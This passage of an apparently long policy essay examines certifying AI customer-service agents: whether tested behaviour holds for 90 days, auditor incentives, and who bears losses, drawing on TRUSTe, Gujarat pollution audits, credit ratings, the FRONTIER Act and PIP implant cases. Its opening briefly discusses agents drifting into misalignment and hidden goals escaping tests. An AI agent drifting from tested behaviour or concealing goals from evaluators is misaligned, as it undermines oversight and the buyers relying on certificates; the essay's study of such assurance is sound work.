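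Their own experiment was inconclusive. They saw little drift in one model, while misalignment in GPT-4o-mini rose and then fell. They think the hypothesis is probably false for current agents, but leave open whether it will apply to more powerful ones.

This reply works better against hidden goals than against ordinary mistakes. The refund agent might store a wrong rule about parcel strikes without having any secret aim, and the tests would miss it because no test conversation mentions strikes. Better tests would help, and so would restoring the memory that the certifier tested. If the model is fixed and the agent stores everything it learns in its notes, restoring the old notes removes whatever it has learned since. The vendor has to restore all of them, because the content of a deleted note can survive in a summary made from it.

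### What the evidence supports for 90 days

The evidence is most favourable for an agent with a fixed model and a memory that the vendor regularly restores or limits to a tested age. Such an agent may fail often, but Cao and colleagues' repeated runs suggest that thorough tests would reveal many of its failures before the sale. These studies contain no evidence that a fixed model gets worse merely with time. A certifier could reasonably expect its failure rate to stay about the same for 90 days in the same kinds of conversation, but this is an inference that no one has tested over that period. It doesn't extend to new kinds of customers or attacks.

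The evidence suggests that an agent whose memory keeps growing will not stay within its limits. Several studies found that violations or errors increased, and none found that agents recovered without help. The retailer should assume that the agent will change unless the vendor has tested it with a memory as old as it will be on day 90.

A hosted model falls between the other two cases. The four-month study detected no change at most addresses, so a 90-day promise would often hold, but only by luck unless a contract keeps the model fixed. Rules in the payment software hold in all three cases, provided nobody changes the software.

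### A field study that would settle more

A better study would follow agents doing real work at perhaps 20 retailers for six months. One retailer isn't enough, because all of its conversations share the same policy, customers and accidents. At each retailer, the researchers would randomly assign customers to one of four versions of the agent:

- a frozen model whose memory returns to its tested state every night
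- a frozen model with a growing memory
- a model that the vendor updates as usual, with the nightly memory reset
- an updated model with a growing memory

The researchers would have to run the frozen model on computers they control, since a provider might change a hosted model without notice. All four versions would face the same holidays, strikes and refund tricks, so comparing them would show what caused any decline.

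| Where failures increase | Likely cause | Consequence for certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Only with a growing memory | Stored notes | Limit the age of the memory |
| Only with an updated model | The updates | Let the certificate lapse when the model changes |
| Only with both | A bad combination of the two | Test each new model with old memory |
| In all four versions | New customers or attacks | Monitor live use and keep terms short |
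| In none | No detectable decline | A 90-day forecast is reasonable for similar agents |

Every month, testers would send each version new conversations from a sealed set. They would also give a team of attackers the same budget each month, to find out whether attacks become easier as people learn about the agent. Reviewers would judge test and real conversations without knowing the date or the version.

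The researchers would count failures separately by severity, from a refund that is a few dollars too high to a payment to a stranger. They would publish in advance how they will classify failures and how large an increase they will treat as important. They would also check whether the agents that did best in the first day's tests made the fewest mistakes with real customers.

A study of this size could detect large changes but not small ones. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 independent conversations from the first month and another 10,000 from the last, all with the same version of the agent. They would have about an 84% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 10 wrong refunds per 10,000 conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2, they would need around 180,000 conversations from each month.

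To find wrong refunds, the reviewers need to read only the conversations that end in a refund, about 2,000 in every 10,000. With four versions and two rounds, that makes 16,000 refunds, or 800 at each of the 20 retailers. Disclosures of private data can happen in any conversation, so the reviewers would need a separate sample for those.

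## Who should choose and pay the certifier?

The vendor usually pays for testing on this scale, and under AIUC-1 it also picks its auditor. This is convenient because the vendor knows the product and wants the sale, but it means the auditor's income comes from the companies it judges.

### Why certificates sell, and how the market fails

Certificates sell because buyers can't see the quality of a product. The economist George Akerlof described the problem in 1970, with second-hand cars as his example. Suppose a good refund agent is worth $100,000 a year to the retailer and a bad one is worth nothing. If four agents in five are good and the retailer can't tell which, it will offer at most $80,000. A vendor that spends $90,000 a year running a good agent then drops out, and the bad agents remain. A believable certificate would let the good vendor charge what its agent is worth.

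Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the condition a certificate must meet to be useful:

P(certificate | good) > P(certificate | bad)

For a certificate to be useful, good agents must hold it more often than bad ones do. That depends on who applies as well as who passes, and weak vendors often have more reason to apply. An unknown vendor may have no other way to look respectable, whereas a well-known one can sell on its reputation.

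In a hypothetical market of 100 agents, 80 fail in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and 20 fail in 1 of every 1,000. All 20 of the less reliable agents apply for a certificate, but only 20 of the more reliable ones do. The certifier passes any agent that completes the test without failing.

| Length of test | Good agents certified | Bad agents certified | Bad share of certified agents |
|---|---|---|---|
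| 500 conversations | 20 | 12 | 38% |
| 5,000 conversations | 19 | About 0.1 | 0.7% |

A retailer that picked an agent at random from the whole market would get a bad one 20% of the time. Bad agents make up a larger share of the applicants for certification, and the short test passes so many of them that a certified agent is more likely to be bad than one picked at random. The long test rejects enough bad agents to make a certified agent the safer choice.

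Every vendor prefers the short test. It gives the bad ones a 61% chance of passing instead of 0.7%, and it costs the good ones a tenth as much and fails fewer of them by chance. If buyers see only the word "certified", the strict certifier loses both good and bad vendors as customers. The retailer would have to compare test lengths, sampling methods and judges to know which certifier to trust, and few retailers can do that.

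### Trust seals on websites

Edelman looked for this effect among the privacy seals that websites display on their registration and checkout pages. The data covered about half a million of the most visited sites, which a company called SiteAdvisor had rated for safety. Its software entered a new email address into every form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned them for spyware.

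TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of seals, had certified 924 of the sites. SiteAdvisor marked 50 of them, or 5.4%, as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without the seal. The seal holders still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads and adjusted for traffic. These checks matter because TRUSTe's customers may have run more complicated sites, where a safety test can find more problems.

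TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' statements about themselves and on user complaints. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years and concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

The quality of TRUSTe's members also fell over time. It had 28 members in January 1998, and SiteAdvisor's later ratings marked none of them as untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554, including little-visited sites, and 3.4% were rated untrustworthy. Edelman's comparison assumes that the sites' practices had not changed by the time they were rated. The suggested explanation is that reputable early members give a seal a good name, and weaker companies then pay to join because consumers are slow to notice the decline. The early holders of AIUC-1 include KPMG, so their record may not predict how companies that join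 later will behave.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, writing that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Edelman's result could hold even if both statements are true, because turning away 12% of applicants isn't enough when the operators of bad sites are especially keen to apply.

A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, required its members to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints. Three of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. If BBBOnLine's true rate had also been 2.5%, there would still have been a 7% chance of finding three or fewer untrustworthy sites. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate suggests that BBBOnLine's were slightly less trustworthy than those without its seal. So the evidence that strictness improved quality is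 weak, and strictness probably limited the seal's growth. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and later closed the programme to new ones, seemingly because so few sites had joined.

The study is also limited because SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, whereas TRUSTe certified privacy practices, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. For AI agents, the TRUSTe result applies best to requirements that a vendor can meet with documents alone, and less well to AIUC-1's quarterly attacks on the agent. It does not show that every certificate attracts bad vendors.

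### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Better evidence on who should pay comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

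*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes plants that chose and paid their own auditors. Everyone involved said the audit reports were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it would have cost to take the measurements.

The trial included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly moved half of them to a new arrangement for two years:

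- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

Late in the second year, the same agencies made surprise visits to a random sample of plants that had kept the old system. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often just below it, where it would attract little attention. The new arrangement cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditor's work under both systems, so it didn't come from using more honest auditors. Plants under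 the new arrangement then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

The trial introduced all four changes together, so it can't show which of them caused the effect. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence, from outside the random comparison, that paying auditors for accuracy added to the effect in the second year. It would be rash to infer that a central pool alone is enough, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of a recheck could collect the fee without doing the inspection.

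Rechecks could help catch false reports about an agent, even with far fewer conversations than the original audits. Suppose an auditor reports no wrong refunds in 30,000 conversations, but the agent actually fails in 1 of every 1,000. An honest auditor would have found about 30 failures. A second team that ran only 3,000 conversations would expect to find about three, which would make the first report very doubtful. Rechecking a fifth of all audits at a tenth of their original size would add only 2% to the cost of testing.

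Small lies are harder to catch. If the agent fails in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, the recheck has a 74% chance of finding no failures, and an honest auditor could also have found none by luck. The overseer would have to look for a pattern across many audits by the same firm. It would also need a frozen copy of the agent, since a vendor could otherwise blame any difference on an update.

Another difference between the two markets is that the law required Gujarat's factories to have a report. The regulator barely read the reports, so the factories bought the cheapest ones. A vendor that seeks a voluntary certificate needs buyers to trust it, which gives the certifier some reason to protect its reputation. The certifier has less reason to do so when a buyer's purchasing department checks only whether the vendor has a certificate.

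### Credit ratings before 2008

Zeltser argues in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the closest precedent is the credit rating agency paid by the company it rates. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of credit ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one rating agency that both judged bundles of debt known as CDOs. The team closer to the business side was less accurate than the team that monitored ratings, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

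Neither study randomly assigned who paid, and companies that bring an agency a lot of business may differ from its other clients in other ways. Still, a lack of skill or data does not easily explain the difference within one agency, because the agency evidently had people who could do better.

Credit ratings and agent certificates both contain a forecast, so nobody can prove on the day of signing that one is too generous. Many ratings or certificates can also be wrong at once. If 50 certified agents run on the same model, a trick that fools one may fool them all. But the retailer can discover a bad certificate sooner than the bond investors discovered bad ratings, because an agent that pays ten wrong refunds a day gives reviewers many errors to find. The precedent is therefore more worrying for rare disasters than for everyday mistakes.

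Many countries also used the ratings in regulation, so some investors needed them whether or not they thought them accurate. Zhang and Xu propose requiring platforms to admit certified agents, which could create the same kind of demand for certificates.

### Four arrangements for AI

Existing schemes and proposals place the choice and the cost in different hands.

| Arrangement | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | What leniency costs |
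|---|---|---|---|
| One firm certifies and insures | The vendor picks the auditor, and the firm runs the tests | The vendor | Claims, as far as the firm bears them |
| Government licenses competing verifiers | The developer | The developer | The verifier's licence |
| Developers must carry insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | Claims, up to the limit of the policy |
| A public body assigns auditors | The public body | Developers, through a pool | Pay and future assignments |

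**One firm certifies and insures.** AIUC writes AIUC-1, tests and certifies agents, and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser reports criticism from Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. A firm that profits from each certificate and policy has reasons to write requirements that vendors can meet and to pass the vendors that apply.

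AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives the company a reason to certify strictly, because it would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. This is a serious argument, since TRUSTe lost nothing when it certified a bad site. A firm that handles claims also learns which controls fail, so it can improve its standard faster than a certifier that never hears about the failures.

The reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Zeltser gives no figure, and a company can sell insurance while passing most of the risk to other insurers. Suppose a bad agent fails in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and the average wrong refund is $40, so the agent costs the retailer about $146,000 a year. Suppose also that the certifier earns $60,000 from certifying and insuring the vendor, and that its policy covers these refunds. If the certifier bears the whole loss, it loses $86,000 by passing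 the agent. If it bears a tenth of the loss, it makes about $45,000. It breaks even if it bears 41%.

Even a certifier that kept the whole risk would lose money only on agents it insured. A vendor that took the certificate but declined the policy would pay the certifier a fee and have no right to claim for losses. Buyers could reasonably ask AIUC what share of each loss it retains and how many certified agents it insures, because the founders' argument is plausible but can't be checked without those figures.

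**Government licenses competing verifiers.** The government would decide what outcome it wants and license private firms, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to judge whether developers achieve it. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters think agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules can't keep up. They expect competing verifiers to be closer to the technology. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, likes that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate in practice.

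The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, sets out the most detailed version. It covers disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an IVO, so the refund agent's vendor would almost certainly be exempt. The act's rules for verifiers could still serve as a model for agent certification.

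An applicant for a licence would submit a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, describing its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. It would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose its sources of funding. Once licensed, the IVO would assess the developer's safety practices at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad one. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report it within seven days. Certification of agents could usefully adopt the same rule.

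The developer would still choose the IVO and pay it. A separate part of the July bill covers yearly audits of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. It bans any financial interest between auditor and developer, and any payment that depends on the audit's result. The section on IVOs has no such ban and leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations. Even if an IVO's fee didn't depend on the result, the developer could hire a more lenient IVO next time.

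The main check on an IVO is the threat of losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Under Secretary would also revoke it if the IVO departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

Lawsuits would put very little extra pressure on verifiers to be careful. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over catastrophes involving models it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. It would owe nothing for harm caused by carelessness, or for property damage alone even if it had been dishonest. There is a case for some protection, since a small firm could not survive a $1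 billion claim and might refuse the work. But complete immunity for carelessness removes the pressure to be careful that insurers would otherwise apply.

Revoking an IVO's license works poorly as a safeguard if the government waits for a disaster first. Suppose a lenient IVO raises a developer's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The developer still has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. To catch the IVO sooner, the government would have to judge the quality of its assessments, which requires much of the expertise that supporters think the government lacks. Licensing might work better for ordinary agents, which fail often enough for a regulator to compare failure rates between different certifiers' customers.

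These details come from the July bill, and the revision may change them. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan announced that she had released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July bill, has not formally joined it. A rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies instead.

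The lack of binding standards matters because a verifier needs something definite to verify. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups urged the Senate to have the government set mandatory safety standards and require independent audits, but didn't specify who should pick the auditor. That question is becoming urgent because, according to Hashim and colleagues, a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

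AI Frontiers considers the developer's power to select and pay its independent verification organization (IVO) a key design flaw, and would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. Insurers would then risk their own capital on their assessments, so an insurer that hired a lenient assessor would have to pay for the mistake itself.

The refund agent shows why this could work. If one agent in five is as bad as the one above, an insurer that accepts every vendor at the same premium can expect to lose about $29,000 a year per agent on the bad ones. A test of 5,000 conversations at 10 cents each costs $500 and catches nearly all of them. The insurer would be willing to pay for the test and would want an accurate result. It could also charge vendors less if their agents have a hard payment limit, which would give vendors a reason to install one even if no standard requires it.

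However, an insurer cares about the losses it might have to pay, and these can be much smaller than the harm. If a policy pays at most $5 million and an agent could cause $50 million of damage, the insurer has little reason to worry about the other $45 million. It also has no reason to test for harms that never lead to a claim, such as small privacy breaches that customers don't discover. And it would have almost no past claims to use in pricing cover for catastrophes.

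Competition could also weaken the insurer's checks. A vendor can shop for a policy as easily as for an auditor, and an insurer that wants new business may skip the inspection, especially if claims take years to arrive. A law requiring insurance would therefore need to set minimum cover and have a regulator check that insurers could pay claims. The proposal is strongest for frequent, measurable losses, because the insurer soon learns whether its assessor was right.

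**A public body assigns auditors.** The Gujarat arrangement would carry over to AI agents fairly directly. Vendors would pay a fee into a pool, and a public body would randomly assign each vendor a qualified auditor at a fixed price. Another team would recheck some of the results, and auditors whose findings held up would earn more. A vendor couldn't threaten to take its business elsewhere. This arrangement has the best evidence behind it, although that evidence comes from audits of industrial pollution.

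This scheme would be a lot of work for the public body, which would have to set the fee, judge the auditors and organise the rechecks. If it set the fee too low, auditors would cut corners, as they did in Gujarat. If it accepted weak auditors, some vendors would be assigned one at random and could not switch. AIUC-1 has only five established audit firms, so there would be few to assign from, and any firm that already advised the vendor would have to be excluded. Auditors would also have less reason to invent better tests if good work didn't bring them more customers. Bonuses for finding faults that other auditors missed might help.

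The political record of reform is discouraging. Audited companies value the freedom to choose their auditors, and they lobby to keep it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. When the US Congress overhauled company audits in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission spoke in favour of forcing companies to rotate their auditors. Congress created an oversight body but did not require rotation.

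For an ordinary business agent, assigning auditors to vendors and rechecking some of the audits looks like the best approach, and insurance is a useful addition where losses are easy to count. Both could start without a new law. AIUC already decides which firms may audit against its standard, so it could assign them to vendors at random, collect the fees itself and pay a firm outside its control to recheck one audit in five. AIUC would still need someone else to check its own tests.

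## Who bears the loss when a certified agent fails?

Even a well-chosen auditor will sometimes certify an agent that later fails. Suppose the vendor installs a faulty update at the start of week three, and the retailer stops the agent four weeks later. By then the agent has wrongly paid 280 refunds of $40 each, a total of $11,200, and given strangers the addresses and order histories of 500 customers. All this time, the vendor's website has displayed the certificate for version 4.2.

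The law differs between countries, but the claims tend to follow the same pattern.

| Claim | Usual legal basis | What the certificate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer against retailer | Contract, data-protection law, negligence | May help show that the retailer took care |
| Retailer against vendor | Contract, misrepresentation | Binds the vendor if the contract adopts it |
| Customer against vendor | Product liability, for injury and some damage to property or data | Rarely a defence |
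| Retailer or customer against certifier | Negligent misrepresentation | It is the statement on which the claim rests |

### Customers against the retailer

When an agent issues a refund by mistake, the retailer usually bears the loss. The retailer can ask for the money back, but few would sue over $40. If the agent sends one customer's refund to another, the retailer still owes the first customer. That debt doesn't depend on whether the retailer was careless, so the certificate is no defence.

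Customers may also rely on what an agent tells them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded the passenger about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation. A certificate could be evidence of such care, provided the tests covered that kind of question.

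In Europe, the 500 customers whose details leaked could claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The retailer decides why and how the agent uses their data, so it has to compensate them for damage caused by a breach of the regulation unless it proves it was in no way responsible. The customers have to show actual damage, but a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough. The GDPR lets companies use approved certifications as one element in showing compliance, but certification doesn't reduce their responsibility. A private certificate whose criteria no data-protection authority has approved is only ordinary evidence.

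The certificate can also hurt the retailer's case. The sample certificate lists a new model as an event that ends its assurance. If the retailer knew about the update and kept the agent running without a retest, a customer's lawyer could use that list to show that the retailer ignored a warning.

### The retailer against the vendor

The retailer's best claim is usually under its contract with the vendor, if that contract includes the certificate's limits. Under the sample certificate, the vendor repays wrong refunds beyond 1 in 10,000 conversations. That limit allows 28 wrong refunds over the four weeks, so the vendor would owe the retailer $10,080 for the other 252.

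The data leak could cost much more. If it costs the retailer $300,000 and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees of $90,000, the retailer bears at least $210,000 of the loss. A vendor can therefore agree to a strict limit on how often the agent fails and still leave the buyer with most of the loss from a rare, expensive failure.

A misrepresentation claim depends more on timing. If another retailer signs in week four because of the certificate on the vendor's website, it has a good argument that the vendor misled it, because the certified version, 4.2, is no longer running. The retailer in the example signed when the certificate was accurate, so it has to show that the vendor broke a promise to keep the certified version or report changes. A negligence claim would often add little, because many American courts let the contract between two businesses determine who bears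 purely financial losses.

### The Good Housekeeping seal

The retailer may have no contract with the certifier, which the vendor hired. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the California Court of Appeal held that a certifier can still owe a duty of care to someone who relied on its seal without having a contract with it.

In March 1966 a woman bought a pair of shoes, slipped in them on her vinyl kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. Advertisements for the shoes carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a magazine published by Hearst. The magazine told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were "good ones". The woman alleged in her complaint that Hearst took money for the advertising and the use of the seal, but had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

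The trial court dismissed her claims against Hearst, but the appeals court allowed her to sue for negligent misrepresentation. Hearst had lent its reputation to the shoes for its own profit, and could foresee that some shoppers would trust its seal more than the shop or the manufacturer. It therefore had a duty to use ordinary care in issuing the seal, even though it had no contract with her.

She still had to show that she had relied on the seal. She said that she had often read the magazine, believed that products with the seal had been tested, and bought the shoes because of it. The retailer could show similar reliance if its purchasing records mention the certificate, but a customer who opened a chat window without knowing the certificate existed could not.

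Hearst raised two defences that an AI certifier might also try. It argued first that the seal's promise to replace or refund a defective product limited its liability. The court held that this contractual promise did not limit liability for an injury caused by careless misrepresentation. Hearst also argued that "good ones" was only an opinion. The court answered that Hearst could be liable for careless statements of opinion as well as fact, because it had presented itself as a disinterested third party with special knowledge.

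Some disclaimers may still protect a certifier. Hearst's refund clause tried to limit what an injured buyer could recover, whereas the sceptic's certificate narrows the claim itself to a statement that the certifier tested version 4.2 in February and makes no prediction about later failures. If that statement is accurate, a buyer will struggle to find anything false in it. The certifier would face more legal risk if it printed "robust" on a badge and put the limits in an annex that few buyers read.

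The court refused to let the woman sue Hearst for breach of warranty or under strict liability, which doesn't require carelessness. Hearst had at most examined samples, so it would be unfair to hold it liable for one badly made pair of shoes. Software differs because every copy of a given version is the same, so testing one copy tests them all. After an update, though, the certifier is in much the same position as Hearst, because it hasn't examined the version in use.

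*Hanberry* is a limited precedent. The court assumed the woman's allegations were true and never found that Hearst had been careless or that the shoes were defective. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal called it the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its magazine.

### Losing money without being hurt

The refund agent's failures cause financial and privacy losses, but no physical injury. According to Justia's *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms, Inc*, a California court ruled in 2021 against a shopper who complained that chicken labelled "American Humane Certified" came from birds that had not been treated humanely. The court held that her claim of negligent certification failed because she had suffered no physical injury.

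The law firm Severson explains that California recognises negligent misrepresentation in two situations. One covers endorsements of products that physically harm someone, as in *Hanberry*. The other covers information given for a business purpose, but only a limited group of people can sue. The California Supreme Court applied a similar limit to financial auditors in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Auditors could be liable for careless misstatements to people they meant to influence, but not to everyone who might read the report.

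The retailer could fall into that limited group. The sceptic's certificate mentions "the retailer's configuration", which shows that the certifier knew who would rely on it and for what. The retailer would have a weaker case if it had relied on a public badge meant for any possible buyer. The retailer's customers would probably have no claim against the certifier in California, because they have neither physical injuries nor a certificate addressed to them. A certifier that knowingly issues a false certificate risks a fraud claim, which a wider group of people can usually bring.

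### The breast-implant cases

The largest body of law on certifiers' liability comes from cases about Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with a cheap, unapproved gel. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system as a notified body, a private organisation that an EU member state authorises to assess products under European law.

Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports that the certifier TÜV carried out thirteen checks at PIP between 1997 and 2010 without finding a breach. PIP sold nearly a million of the defective breast implants, and estimates put the number of victims at 400,000. The company went into liquidation in 2010, so the women looked to TÜV for compensation. An AI vendor with little money could likewise leave its customers to seek compensation from the certifier.

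Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received the implants in Germany, sued TÜV there for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that the company was not using approved silicone. The German court asked the EU's highest court what European law required of TÜV. Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) gave three answers:

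- A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine products or read the manufacturer's business records.
- If evidence suggests that a product may not comply, the body must take all the steps needed to meet its obligations.
- The body's work is meant to protect patients, but national law decides when they can claim compensation from it.

Before that ruling, courts in the two countries had reached opposite conclusions. According to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a French commercial court held TÜV liable in 2013, while every German court to consider the question had rejected liability. Schmitt lost when her case returned to Germany, but in another case, in 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a notified body can be liable to patients under German law.

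The French litigation took longer. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision in 2018. Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) then reconsidered the case. In separate proceedings, Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) held TÜV liable, the first time an appeal court had done so. It accepted the claims of 13,456 people and rejected 6,205 whose papers didn't show that they had the certified model.

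The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, care and vigilance. The most important evidence was the purchase records, which TÜV's auditors had examined. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined. It had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from the records, but had not added false purchases of the approved gel.

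TÜV argued that comparing PIP's gel purchases with its implants was complicated, because PIP used many materials and held stocks of them, and that European law required such a check only when there were signs of a problem. The court agreed with that principle but treated the missing purchases as such a sign. It also accepted the appeal court's finding that an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Simply asking the supplier about deliveries would have confirmed the fraud.

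TÜV's French sister company was liable too, because its auditors had taken part in the checks under a subcontract. Under AIUC-1, both AIUC and the outside auditor could arguably be liable for similar reasons.

The court still quashed part of the judgment. The appeal court had made TÜV pay for implants dating back to April 2001, although PIP began using the unapproved gel in late 2002 and the suspicious records dated from 2004. Because those findings contradicted each other, an appeal court in Lyon had to reconsider compensation. In May 2023, thirteen years after inspectors discovered the fraud, experts were still assessing thousands of individual claims, which is too slow for a retailer to include compensation in its budget.

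### Software that changes after certification

*Schmitt* and the French decisions interpret a medical device law meant to protect patients. No such law covers a private certificate for a refund agent, so courts could well demand less of its certifier. But the distinction between routine checks and signs of trouble would suit software that keeps changing, because nobody can inspect every conversation.

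Suppose the certifier receives a weekly list of the versions in use. On day 15 the list shows version 4.3 instead of 4.2, and the certifier does nothing. This resembles the missing gel because the certifier already has a record that doesn't match its certificate. Under the sceptic's certificate, two wrong refunds in a weekly sample would be another clear sign, because the certifier promised to suspend the certificate on that result.

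The amount a retailer could recover from the certifier would also depend on when the certifier could first have noticed the new version. If that was day 22, the certifier has a good argument that it didn't cause the 70 or so wrong refunds paid in the week before. If it then left the certificate in place until day 90, the agent would pay about 690 more wrong refunds, costing $27,600. To recover this money, the retailer would have to show that it would have stopped or restricted the agent if the certifier had warned it.

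Holding certifiers liable for carelessness could discourage the monitoring that buyers need most. Monitoring an agent produces evidence that can later be used to prove the certifier's carelessness, while a certifier that tests only once has few records to misread. A certification scheme can reduce the problem by requiring a minimum amount of monitoring, so that certifiers can't avoid liability by doing less.

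TÜV's lawyer complained that PIP, which had committed the deception, was missing from the case. PIP's founder had been convicted of defrauding TÜV. When a vendor deliberately deceives its certifier, it seems fair that the vendor should pay first and the certifier should pay only for losses that reasonable care would have prevented. But if the vendor is bankrupt, a certifier that is only partly to blame may be the only party left to pay.

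### Europe's new product liability rules

Under product liability, an injured person who claims from a manufacturer has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies these rules to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and makes clear that software, including software that runs in the cloud, is a product.

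Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect comes from an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective.

According to the directive's recitals, substantially modifying a product through an update or continued learning counts as putting it on the market at the time of the change. An agent sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a large enough update in 2027. Anyone other than the manufacturer who makes such a modification outside the manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. This might apply to a retailer that adds a dangerous new tool to an agent.

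A certificate isn't a defence in itself, but the tests behind it may help the manufacturer show that the product was as safe as people could expect. They may also help a claimant who presents a plausible case, because a court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include rounds of tests that the agent failed. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

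The directive, however, changes very little for the refund agent. It compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. The retailer can't claim because it is a company. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses or privacy breaches on their own, so a customer whose address leaked would still have to claim under the GDPR. The new rules matter more for Bensalem and colleagues' care-home robot, or for an agent that deletes someone's family photographs. A certifier isn't one of the businesses the directive makes liable, so national law still governs claims against it.

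Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. They have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. National laws can also differ on one defence that matters for AI. Manufacturers can normally argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but the directive lets states remove that defence in some circumstances.

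### Connecticut's pilot and California's failed bill

None of these rules gives a certificate much legal force of its own. Connecticut will try giving it some in a pilot that, under the law now in force, runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. Reports disagree about the bill's number and the pilot's starting date because the legislature passed two versions in 2026. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), originally Senate Bill 5, would have started the pilot on 1 July 2027. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), originally House Bill 5222, repealed the section creating the pilot and replaced it with a similar one.

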